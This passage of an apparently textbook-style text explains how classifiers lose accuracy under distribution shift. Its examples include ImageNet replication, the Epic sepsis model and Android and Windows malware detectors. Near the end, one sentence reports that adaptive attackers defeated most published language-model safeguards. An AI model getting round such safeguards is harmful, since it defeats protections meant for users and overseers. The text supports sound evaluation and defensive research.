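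Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated that more computation and data would raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to about 90%. In a small test, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the gap below 100% is therefore a fault of the benchmark, but the rest is still large for anyone who needs security. At 75% robust accuracy, an attacker who can change each pixel by no more than 3% succeeds on one picture in four, and can choose which picture to use.

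## How much accuracy do models lose when the world changes and nobody attacks them?

In published tests, the loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. A model can lose 10 points even when researchers do their best to keep everything the same.

### New photographs of the same things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet about a decade after the originals, following the same steps with the same photo sources and labelling instructions. They then tested existing models on the new pictures. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older model's fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. On ImageNet, the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

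Chance can't explain the drop, since the margins of error were only about one point. Overuse of the old test sets doesn't seem to explain it either. Researchers had spent years tuning models on the same pictures, but the newest models, which would have benefited most from such tuning, generally lost the least. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model lost about as much as other models of similar accuracy, so its defence against tiny pixel changes gave no extra protection here.

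The remaining possible explanation was the pictures themselves. ImageNet's creators had kept pictures that most paid annotators said showed the right object. Recht and colleagues drew three new test sets from one pool of correctly labelled candidates. Compared with the original test set, models scored 2.1 points higher on pictures that annotators picked 93% of the time, 3.2 points lower on those picked 85% of the time, and 11.8 points lower on those picked 73% of the time. Annotators had picked the original pictures 71% of the time, so the 73% set looked like the fair comparison.

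Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the comparison between ImageNet and the new pictures wasn't quite fair, because each picture's selection rate came from only about ten annotators. Suppose 90% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, meaning that 90 people in 100 would pick them, and the rest are doubtful ones that 60 in 100 would pick. Suppose also that only 30% of the new candidates are clear, and the rest are doubtful. Among pictures that 8 of 10 annotators picked, those from ImageNet are mostly clear, but many of the new ones are doubtful pictures that got a high rate by chance. If we asked many more people, an average of 88% would pick these ImageNet pictures, but only 72% would pick the new ones.

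Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each picture and found rates of 85% for the old pictures and 81% for the new. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the ImageNet loss therefore came from harder pictures. The correction doesn't cover CIFAR-10, where two of the researchers had sorted the pictures themselves. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old, even though the models did worse.

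### Other places and later years

Most models face larger changes than this. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets in which the test cases come from new hospitals, cameras, countries or users, from later years, or from groups that are rare in the training data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) covers changes over time alone, with models trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. The table shows some of the drops in performance under ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on past data. One task uses the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived, so guessing would score 50%.

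| Task | Source | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | *WILDS* | Some hospitals | Other hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Species in wildlife photos | *WILDS* | Over 200 cameras | Other cameras | F1, averaged over species | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| Land use in satellite images | *WILDS* | Before 2013 | 2016 onwards | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
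| Land use in satellite images | Yao and colleagues | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | Accuracy | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Gender in school portraits | Yao and colleagues | 1930 to 1970 | After 1970 | Accuracy | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | Yao and colleagues | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | Accuracy | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital | Yao and colleagues | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | AUC | 90.9% | 72.9% |
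| News category from a headline | Yao and colleagues | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | Accuracy | 79.4% | 70.4% |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% in their abstract. In their results for ordinary training, which also include a task on scientific preprints, the average drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. Neither figure estimates the drop for a typical model, because both collections include only datasets with large drops. *WILDS* left out several changes that reduced accuracy only slightly, including some between years and product categories in Amazon and Yelp reviews.

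A drop in accuracy can also overstate the effect of the change if the new cases would be hard for any model. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to count in densely planted fields. Where possible, *WILDS* therefore trains a second model on a mix of old and new data and tests both models on the same new cases. Its satellite figures come from such a comparison, so the 16-point gap there reflects what was missing from the first model's training data. The tumour figures compare images from different hospitals, so part of that 23-point gap may be due to some images being harder to classify.

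This check can also suggest that low accuracy has a cause other than distribution shift. In data on police stops in New York, models that predicted whether a person carried a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training separate models for those groups or locations didn't help, so the more likely cause was noisier data, perhaps because of biased policing.

Some results narrow down the cause. The tumour data contain equal numbers of tumour and healthy images in both training and testing, so changed class frequencies can't explain the loss. Earlier research on similar images found that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue, so changed inputs are the likely cause. In the mortality task, a different death rate alone wouldn't change AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived. The 18-point loss must therefore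 have another cause, such as new treatments, although that result varied by about 9 points between training runs. For preprints, the relation between input and label changed. The phrase "neural network attack" in a title was once a sign of a computer security paper, but later increasingly of a machine learning paper.

One change can also worsen the effect of another. In the *WILDS* satellite data, the accuracy gap between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. A company that tested its model on new regions and new years separately could miss that gap.

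### A sepsis alarm at other hospitals

The health-records company Epic Systems developed a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

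Most of this gap in accuracy probably comes from a stricter test rather than from the model ageing. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the University of Michigan study, blames Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after treatment had begun. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order is a good sign of sepsis in old records, but by the time it appears, the doctor already suspects an infection. So the model was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed, and it would have looked worse under the stricter test even in 2015.

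*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites later tests of the same model in different places, where its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 and beat the old one in all four systems. But it also had a new learning method and a better definition of sepsis, so the study doesn't show how much the local tuning contributed. The new version's AUCs may also be somewhat too high, because doctors saw its alerts, but not the old version's, and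 could respond with the tests and antibiotics that later count towards a sepsis diagnosis.

Some eight to twelve years after its training data, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 at one health system to 0.84 at another. The hospital seems to matter more than the year, because if age were the main problem, the old version should have done poorly at all four health systems.

Class frequencies also matter, though AUC doesn't reflect them. At Michigan, where about 4.1% of the patients analyzed had sepsis, the new version caught 60% of cases at a threshold where 13% of its alarms were correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of patients had sepsis. With the same detection and false alarm rates as at Michigan, only about 6% of alarms there would be correct. The observed share was 20%, because the model raised far fewer false alarms at MetroHealth.

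### Forecasts during a pandemic

In 2008, researchers at Google built a model that estimated flu from search queries. It worked well at first, but by 2013 it was predicting about twice as much flu as there was. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that people had changed how they searched, partly because Google had changed its product. If so, this is another case of a prediction system changing the data it relies on.

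COVID-19 changed far more at once. CSET, writing during the pandemic, describes a widely used University of Washington model whose predictions of COVID deaths were repeatedly wrong. Lockdowns changed how many people fell ill, and new testing rules changed how many of the sick appeared in the data. If a region doubles its testing, reported cases can rise sharply without any additional infections, and a model that relies on reported cases may then predict too many deaths. Most of the models that worked predicted only five days ahead. Sudden changes in what people bought also disrupted models for online retail, inventory and fraud detection. CSET gives no error figures for any of these models, so these examples are weaker evidence than the tests above.

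Some models still work during a pandemic, however. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a model built on emergency visits from 2006 to 2008 and tested from April 2009 to June 2010, during the H1N1 flu pandemic. The developers aimed to catch 80% of severe sepsis cases, and the model caught 76%, with false alarms for 4.7% of the other patients. It used only blood pressure, temperature, age, heart rate and white blood cell count.

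### Features that predict by accident

A model may rely on a *shortcut*, or spurious feature, which correlates with the label in its training data but has no lasting connection to it.

Suppose a laboratory trains a tumour detector on 2,000 slides, half of them with tumours. The shape of the cells gives the right answer 85% of the time. Most tumour slides happen to come from a cancer centre whose stain is slightly pinker, so colour gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 18.5% of slides, made up of 14.25% where colour is right and 4.25% where shape is right. The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour, and it is 95% accurate on held-out slides.

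Then a new hospital buys the detector. All its slides are pink, so the detector reports a tumour every time and is right on half of them. A rule based on shape would still be right 85% of the time. The laboratory could not have discovered this from its held-out slides, on which colour was 10 points more accurate than shape.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* tells a well-known story about the US Army, in which a classifier seemed to recognise tanks in a forest perfectly. It had learned to recognise shadows instead, because the photographs with and without tanks were taken at different times of day. The textbook gives no source.

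*WILDS* tested models that detect toxic comments on news articles. Earlier research had found that such models can treat the mention of certain groups, such as Muslims or gay people, as a sign of toxicity. Average accuracy was 92.2%. When comments were grouped by which of eight identities they mentioned and whether they were toxic, the lowest group accuracy was 56.0%. Some of those comments may be harder to judge, but training that gave more weight to the worst group raised the lowest accuracy to 70.0%, so at least 14 points of the 36-point gap came from how the model had learned.

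### Better models usually lose less

Despite such cases, accuracy on familiar data often predicts very well which model will do best on new data. For each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 pictures, models gained about 1.7 points on the new ones. On ImageNet, they gained about 1.1.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability

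$$\Phi(s - \tau),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it. If every new picture is harder by the same amount, then $\Phi^{-1}$ of the accuracy falls by the same amount for every classifier. This fits the CIFAR-10 results remarkably well. The fall from 98.4% to 95.5% and the fall from 88.5% to 77.5% both come to 0.45 on this scale. The stronger model lost 8 points less, but both faced the same increase in difficulty. Recht and colleagues caution that this is only one possible explanation.

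Miller, Taori and colleagues found similarly strong correlations for satellite images and wildlife photographs in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The correlations held across model types, amounts of training data and lengths of training, but were weaker for the tumour images and for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a related pattern in how often pairs of models agree, which can help to predict accuracy on new data.

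The correlation can also turn negative. In the tumour example, suppose each of several detectors follows colour on a different share $q$ of slides and shape on the rest. Their accuracy is $85 + 10q$ percent on the old slides and $85 - 35q$ percent at the new hospital, so a detector that scores one point higher on the old slides scores 3.5 points lower at the new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation. Intuitively, a model that tries to fit mislabelled examples has to give weight to features unrelated to the label, which may do little harm until those features change.

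### Special training has mostly disappointed

Ordinary training picks up whatever predicts the label, so researchers have designed domain generalisation methods, which look for patterns shared by several data sources. *WILDS* tested three of them. CORAL penalises differences between sources in the features' averages and correlations. IRM penalises features that would need a different classifier for each source. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing source or group.

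In 28 comparisons across the ten datasets, these methods scored higher than ordinary training only four times, and three of those were on the toxic comments. There, the worst-served group was present in the training data but rare, so giving it more weight helped. On entirely new sources, the only gain was 1.8 points from CORAL on the wildlife photographs. On the tumour images, CORAL scored almost 11 points lower than ordinary training. *WILDS* notes that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a similar conclusion in 2020 on DomainBed, a collection of older image tests.

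Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods on data that changes over time, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. Choosing among them would have been hard, as two tasks using hospital data from the same years show. A version of CORAL raised the AUC for predicting deaths by 5 points but lowered accuracy on readmissions by 4. EWC, which updates a model while protecting what it learned earlier, raised accuracy on readmissions by 5 points but lowered the AUC for deaths by 11. Results varied so much between training runs that some of these differences may be chance, which is another reason not to rely on them.

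These results suggest that training on several sources with a penalty for differences between them is not enough to identify the features that will keep working, though they don't rule out better methods.

### What predicts a small or a large loss

The model that is most accurate on familiar data is likely to perform best after a given change, but its accuracy doesn't predict how large the loss will be. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the model for hospital deaths started at an AUC of 91% and lost 18 points, while the satellite model started at an accuracy of only 58% and lost 4.

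What a model's features measure is probably a better guide to how much accuracy it will lose. Blood pressure and white cell counts kept most of their meaning during the H1N1 pandemic because they depend on the body's response to infection. Search queries, purchases and antibiotic orders record what people choose to do, and people change their habits. Only a handful of cases support this pattern, but it is a reason to ask what would have to stay the same for each important feature to keep working. The same question applies to labels, such as Epic's billing codes.

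Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The new sepsis model did better at hospitals where more cases began before or soon after arrival, and worse at large referral hospitals with more complicated patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that infections acquired in hospital are harder to predict. A buyer could check a hospital's case mix before installing the model, but four health systems are too few to produce a formula for predicting its accuracy there.

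The most direct way to estimate the loss is to test the model on whole sources left out of training, instead of on random cases. A developer with data from ten hospitals can train on eight, tune on the ninth and test on the tenth, or do the same with successive years. *WILDS* used separate sources for tuning and found that performance on them was generally a good estimate of performance on the final test sources. But this only works for the kinds of change that the developer's data contain. Leaving out one hospital at a time would have revealed much of the variation between hospitals in the sepsis model's accuracy, but not a wrong definition of sepsis that they all shared. Data from 2013 to 2015 could not have shown how a model would perform during COVID-19.

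## Why do malware detectors and other security filters lose their accuracy?

The hospital and satellite models lost accuracy even though nobody was trying to fool them. A malware detector, which classifies programs as harmful or harmless, is exposed to both ordinary change and opponents. Phones, operating systems and honest software change from year to year. Malicious programs change too, because the people who write them earn nothing from a program that every detector blocks.

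### From a program to a score

Drebin, a malware detector for Android apps from 2014, is still a standard example in research. An Android app is a package containing compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares, for example, that the app uses the camera or starts when the phone boots. Drebin reads both without running the app and turns them into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, or whether its code calls the function that returns the phone's ID number. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) counted more than two million such features in its collection of apps. Like the spam filter, Drebin adds up the weights of an app's features and labels the app malicious if the total is above a threshold.

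Most of Drebin's features hardly affect its performance. When Kan and colleagues kept only the 10,000 with the largest weights, it did about as well as before.

Suppose Drebin gives the permission to send text messages a weight of 1.2, reading the phone's ID 0.5 and starting at boot 0.4, and flags apps that score above 1.5. An app that does all three, and secretly texts expensive numbers, scores 2.1 and is flagged. Two years later, its author switches to stealing bank passwords. His new app still reads the phone's ID and starts at boot, but it sends no texts, so it scores 0.9 and passes. It also uses an Android function that Google added after Drebin was trained. No training app contained that function, so its weight is zero, even if an analyst would find it suspicious.

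### Why harmless and malicious programs both change

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) lists three reasons, drawn from earlier research, why malware changes. First, malware writers fix bugs, add functions and adapt their programs to other systems. Second, their build tools change, and a new compiler or library can alter the finished file even if the writer hasn't touched the code. Third, malware writers disguise their programs, for example by encrypting the code so that it unpacks itself only when it runs.

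Some changes to apps are disguises meant to evade detectors. For example, *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) mentions SoumniBot, a malicious app that scrambles its manifest, one of the two things the detector Drebin reads. Apps also change for reasons unrelated to detection, because honest developers add functions and update their compilers, and every new version of Android gives them new functions to call.

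Analysts group malicious programs with shared behaviour into *families*. A new version of an old family usually keeps some of its features, while a new family may keep none. Haque and colleagues found 1,380 families in Android malware from 2013 to 2025, and 1,076 of them first appeared in their data after 2014. Only ten appeared in every year they covered through 2024. Like the spam filter that had never seen a QR code, a detector trained in 2014 faces kinds of malware missing from its training data, and new kinds keep arriving.

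Kalný and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Chow and co-authors in which changes in harmless Android apps, which could cause false alarms, contributed very little to the loss of performance. This is probably because the developer of a calendar app, for example, has no motive to make it unlike earlier calendar apps.

### Why finding attacks is unlike recommending books

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded at recommending products and reading printed text but was rarely used in practice for *intrusion detection*, the search for attacks in network traffic. Researchers had already built many systems that learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else.

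Their main argument is that learning methods are good at finding cases that resemble earlier ones, which is the wrong skill for detecting new attacks. A bookshop can compare a customer with plenty of past purchases of every common kind, but an intrusion detector meant to find new attacks has plenty of normal traffic and no examples of those attacks. It has to assume that its training data cover everything normal and that anything else is hostile. Neither assumption holds on a real network, where traffic varies enormously from one hour to the next and a newly installed backup program can look as strange as an attack.

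Mistakes also do more harm in network security than in book recommendations. A bad recommendation loses at most a sale, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can compromise a whole network. Even a correct alarm may be of little use if it only flags traffic as unusual, because the analyst still has to find out whether it was an attack. Researchers could also seldom test their systems realistically, because organisations don't like to share traffic full of private data. Much of the field relied instead on public collections of simulated traffic from the late 1990s.

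Malware detectors are somewhat better off than intrusion detectors because they learn from labelled examples of both malicious and benign software. These examples help them detect old malware families and their descendants, but they have the same problem as intrusion detectors when a new family shares little with earlier ones.

### When most alarms are false

Attacks are also rare, and Stefan Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) how much this reduces the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious files and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 files are malicious, it catches 950 of them and flags 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones, so 91% of its alarms are correct.

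If only one file in 10,000 is malicious, a million files contain 100 malicious ones. The detector catches 95 of them and flags 9,999 harmless files, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. In general, with recall $r$, false alarm rate $a$ and a malicious share $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}.$$

| Malicious share | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.93 |
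| 1 malicious to 55 harmless | 63% | 0.76 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

The detector is the same in every row. In the last row, even perfect recall would leave precision just under 1%. To make half its alarms correct, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can inspect about 80 suspicious programs a day by hand. At that rate, inspecting the 10,094 alarms from a million files would take 126 days.

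Which row applies depends on where the detector works. Kan and colleagues collected estimates that put the malicious share of Android apps between 6% and 16%. For Windows files, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) uses a ratio of about 1 to 55 as a plausible figure for company computers. The share can be far lower in network traffic. A published F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test cases was malicious.

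### What a fair test does to F1

Kan and colleagues measured how much two common testing mistakes had inflated the measured performance of Android malware detectors. They took 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious, and rebuilt Drebin and DeepDrebin, which feeds Drebin's features into a neural network. Published tests of these detectors had split the apps at random, so Kan and colleagues first ran a similar test, ten-fold cross-validation. This method divides the data at random into ten parts and tests the detector on each part in turn after training it on the other nine. They then trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018.

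| Test | Malicious share, training and test | Drebin's F1 | DeepDrebin's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random split | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Past and future apps together | 10% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Future apps only | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Between the top row and the bottom one, Drebin loses half its F1 without any change to the method.

Random splits inflate F1 because they let the detector train on malware released after the samples it is tested on. Suppose a family has ten versions, released over two years. In ten-fold cross-validation, when one version is tested, each of the others has a 90% chance of being in the training data. The chance that all nine are missing is about $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. Even in a family of two, the other version is in the training data nine times in ten. In real use, the first version of a new family arrives before any other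 version exists. A random split therefore measures how well the detector recognises relatives of malware it was trained on, which is much easier than detecting a new family.

Kan and colleagues propose three conditions for a fair test:

1. Every app in the training data is older than every app in the test.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period come from the same period.
3. The malicious share in the test is close to the share in real use.

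The second condition guards against a shortcut like the pink stain on the tumour slides. If a researcher gets malware from an old archive and harmless apps from this year's app store, a detector can tell them apart by estimating each app's age from whether it uses functions that Android introduced in between. When Kan and colleagues deliberately mismatched the periods, Drebin's F1 was only 0.30, so this mistake can also make a detector look worse than it is.

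Drebin's results show why the third condition matters. Over the four test years, it missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Its F1 of 0.47 implies that it caught about 7,300 malicious apps, giving a recall of 36% and a precision of 70%. If a researcher discards harmless apps until malware rises from 10% to 90% of the test, the ratio of harmless to malicious apps falls from 9:1 to 1:9. False alarms then fall by a factor of 81, to about 40. Precision rises above 99% and F1 rises to 0.53, as Kan and colleagues measured, even though Drebin still misses the same 13,251 apps.

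Developers can, however, choose the share of malware in the *training* data. A larger share makes a detector flag more apps. With 95% malware in the training data, Drebin missed only 5,878 malicious apps, but its false alarms rose to 48,891, and only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. Changing the share reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it doesn't make a detector from 2014 good at recognising malware from 2018.

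To follow the decline, Kan and colleagues calculate F1 for each month and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call *area under time*. For $N$ months with scores $F_1(1), \dots, F_1(N)$ it is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{F_1(k) + F_1(k+1)}{2},$$

essentially an average in which the first and last months count half. Over all 48 months Drebin scores 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. The two are so close that DeepDrebin's lower figure of 0.36 in the table is poor evidence that neural networks age faster. An earlier, shorter study by the same group had suggested the opposite. In the longer test the network did do better in the second year, but its advantage had gone by the third.

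The average also does not show how unevenly Drebin's performance fell. Its yearly scores were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so most of the loss came in the first two years. Near the end, it scored 0.55 in one quarter and 0.14 in the next. A company that checked its detector only in the better quarter might have concluded that the detector was recovering.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Haque and colleagues extended this kind of test to 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test the models on familiar data. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, did best on that test.

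| LightGBM tested on | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The starting score is probably a little too high. One of the held-back months is December 2013, and the model had already trained on most of 2014, so half of that test breaks the first condition of Kan and colleagues. But correcting for this would hardly change the conclusion, since the model went from missing one malicious app in 57 to missing nearly two in three.

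This failure is hard to notice. Suppose an app store receives 9,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps a week. With the original error rates, the detector raises about 1,225 alarms a week, of which 80% are correct. With the later rates, it raises about 476, of which 75% are correct. The store's analysts see fewer alarms, most of them still correct, and could easily conclude that malware has become less common, when 641 malicious apps a week are getting through instead of 17. Users rarely report malware that steals from them unnoticed, so the drop in alarms may go unexplained for a long time.

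The exact numbers are less reliable than the direction of the change. The standard deviation of F1 between years was 28 points for 2016–2017 and 27 for 2018–2025. Since the first period covers only two years, F1 was probably near 87% in 2016 and near 32% in 2017. Haque and colleagues report that it rose again between 2019 and 2022. Malware from those years was apparently more similar to 2014 malware than malware from 2017 was.

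New malware families explain at most part of the loss of accuracy. The share of malicious apps that were the only known member of their family rose from 3% in 2013 to 42% in 2017, when the detectors did badly. But it was even higher in 2019–2022, between 45% and 84%, when they did better. An app from a new family can still request the same permissions as many other malicious apps.

F1 also depends on the share of malware in the test data. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, so that the models would see many kinds of malware. With 10% malware and the same error rates, the F1 of 97.5% on familiar data would have been about 88%, and the later score about 49%. The archive they drew on had little recent malware, so their collection has only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025, with more than 44,000 harmless ones in each year. At the average error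 rates for 2018–2025, a detector would score about 34% in 2024 and 3% in 2025 because malware was so scarce. The other six years would then have to average about 57% to produce the reported 47.2%, and 57% is hardly lower than the score for 2016–2017. So it isn't clear that the detector kept getting worse after 2017. The share of missed malware is a safer guide because it doesn't depend on the number of harmless apps, although the 23 malicious apps from 2025 still count for an eighth of its 2018–2025 average.

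The labels are also imperfect. Like Kan and colleagues, Haque and colleagues labelled apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. An app counted as malicious if at least four of them flagged it and as harmless if none did. Both groups dropped the apps in between, which made up about 9% of the archive by Kan and colleagues' count and are presumably among the hardest to judge. Malware that no antivirus program recognises is labelled harmless, so a detector that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm.

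Antivirus verdicts also change. No antivirus program now flags 5% of the 2017 apps that Haque and colleagues labelled malicious, compared with less than 1% in most other years. These doubtful labels may have made 2017 look slightly worse, but they are too few to explain why a detector missed most of that year's malware. Haque and colleagues also repeated the test using only malware that exactly four programs had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to thirteen. F1 fell steeply in every test, so the decline doesn't depend on how strict the labels are.

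The loss is smaller in other collections. Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM on the 2012 apps in API Graph, a set of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, and found an F1 of 86% on apps from 2013, 67% on those from 2014 and 68% on those from 2015–2018. Alharbi and Syed cite an Android detector whose F1 fell from 99% to 76% within six months. In all these results, the F1 of an Android detector falls a great deal within a year or two if the detector isn't updated, but the results differ on how much it falls and whether it keeps falling after that.

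### Why Windows detectors decline more slowly

Windows malware detectors seem to stay accurate for longer than Android ones. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) tested a LightGBM detector trained on programs from before June 2022. The detector used the features of EMBER, a standard collection of Windows programs. These features describe each file with 2,381 numbers that record such things as how often each byte value occurs and what the file's header contains. The detector's F1 fell steadily from 0.948 on programs from mid-2023 to 0.905 on programs from the second half of 2024, a loss of about 4 points over some 18 months. In the test by Kan and colleagues, Drebin's score fell by 22 points over a similar period, from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.53 in months 16 to 18.

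The platforms may be one reason for the difference. Kan and colleagues point out that Android and its app market change quickly, while Windows has a longer development cycle. PDF files, which can also carry malware, have an even more stable format. On PDFs from 2012, a detector trained on four weeks of data averaged an F1 of 0.97 over the next ten weeks, though ten weeks is too short to show much decline.

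The tests also differ in ways that favour Windows. All the malware in Karbab's test belonged to 17 families that the detector already knew, so the test left out the hardest kind of change, the appearance of new families. Karbab also excluded packed programs, in which the real code is compressed or encrypted, although packing is a common disguise. Nearly every family has 20% of its files in the test set, so dates alone probably did not decide the split. The 4-point figure comes from one test by a single author, so it should be treated as a sign of mild decline under easy conditions.

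A larger test by Kan and colleagues used about 400,000 Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. A detector trained on the first three months of 2017 averaged an F1 of 0.80 over the next 21, but its score dropped clearly in January 2018, when it began to miss more malware. Some of that drop came from the choice of programs, because EMBER's creators had deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 data. The labelling had the opposite effect, because a program counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it, and malware flagged by that many is presumably easy to recognise. Alharbi and Syed report that the creators of a newer edition, EMBER2024, found its detectors resistant to several weeks of drift, but this is again too short a period to show much about drift over several years.

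Windows detectors decline slowly, but a large change in the programs they scan can still make them much less accurate. In another experiment, Karbab took the source code of five known malware families and compiled it at different optimisation levels, which control how much the compiler does to make a program faster or smaller. The level changes the finished file but not what the program does. Karbab tested the EMBER detector on each level after training it on the others. Its F1 was 93% on unoptimised programs and 76% on the most heavily optimised ones. That 17-point gap is four times the drop from 18 months of ordinary change. Windows detectors may have declined slowly simply because malware authors had no need, for a while, to change their programs much.

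### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Even a test that keeps its data in chronological order doesn't measure how well a detector works against attackers who target it. The people who wrote Android malware in 2017 were trying to evade the antivirus programs on their victims' phones. Few of them can have worried about Drebin, a research system, let alone a model that Haque and colleagues trained years later. The accuracy lost in these tests is therefore mostly a side effect of attempts to evade other detectors. If millions of phones relied on Drebin, malware authors would study it, and it might well fail faster. Regret, discussed earlier, has the same problem, since a fixed filter looked good in hindsight because nobody had been attacking it.

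Testing how well a detector resists attackers requires attacking it. A *fixed* test uses malicious cases prepared in advance, which stay the same whatever the detector does. In an *adaptive* test, the attacker knows the defence and changes his approach when it blocks him. A defence can score very well on a fixed test because its designers had those attacks in mind, but fail an adaptive test as soon as the attacker tries something they didn't plan for.

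The gap is likely to be especially wide for programs because malware authors, unlike the attacker in adversarial training, aren't limited to small changes. Karbab defines a valid disguise as any change that preserves what the program does to the computer. Two files can differ almost without limit and still do the same thing, so designers can train only on the disguises they think of, which won't be all of them.

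A successful adaptive attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed one proves only that this attacker, with the knowledge and time he had, didn't find one. A fixed test is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for comparing detectors on known threats, but it doesn't show whether a detector would withstand even one attacker who adapts to it. The same gap between fixed and adaptive tests has appeared in safeguards for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published safeguards, most of them reported as nearly unbroken. Attackers who adapted to each safeguard defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

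## Can a system tell that its world has changed?

An app store whose detector misses 641 malicious apps a week instead of 17 may notice only that it gets fewer alarms. To learn more, it can compare new apps with old ones, compare the detector's recent outputs with earlier ones, or check some verdicts by hand. Only the hand checks measure errors directly. A system can also decline to classify cases that its training data give it no basis for judging, which makes some guarantees possible even when the inputs change arbitrarily.

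### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the share of a message's area covered by images. For every possible value, it compares the fraction of old messages below that value with the fraction of new messages below it, and takes the largest gap. With 1,000 messages in each set, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 6 percentage points only 5% of the time.

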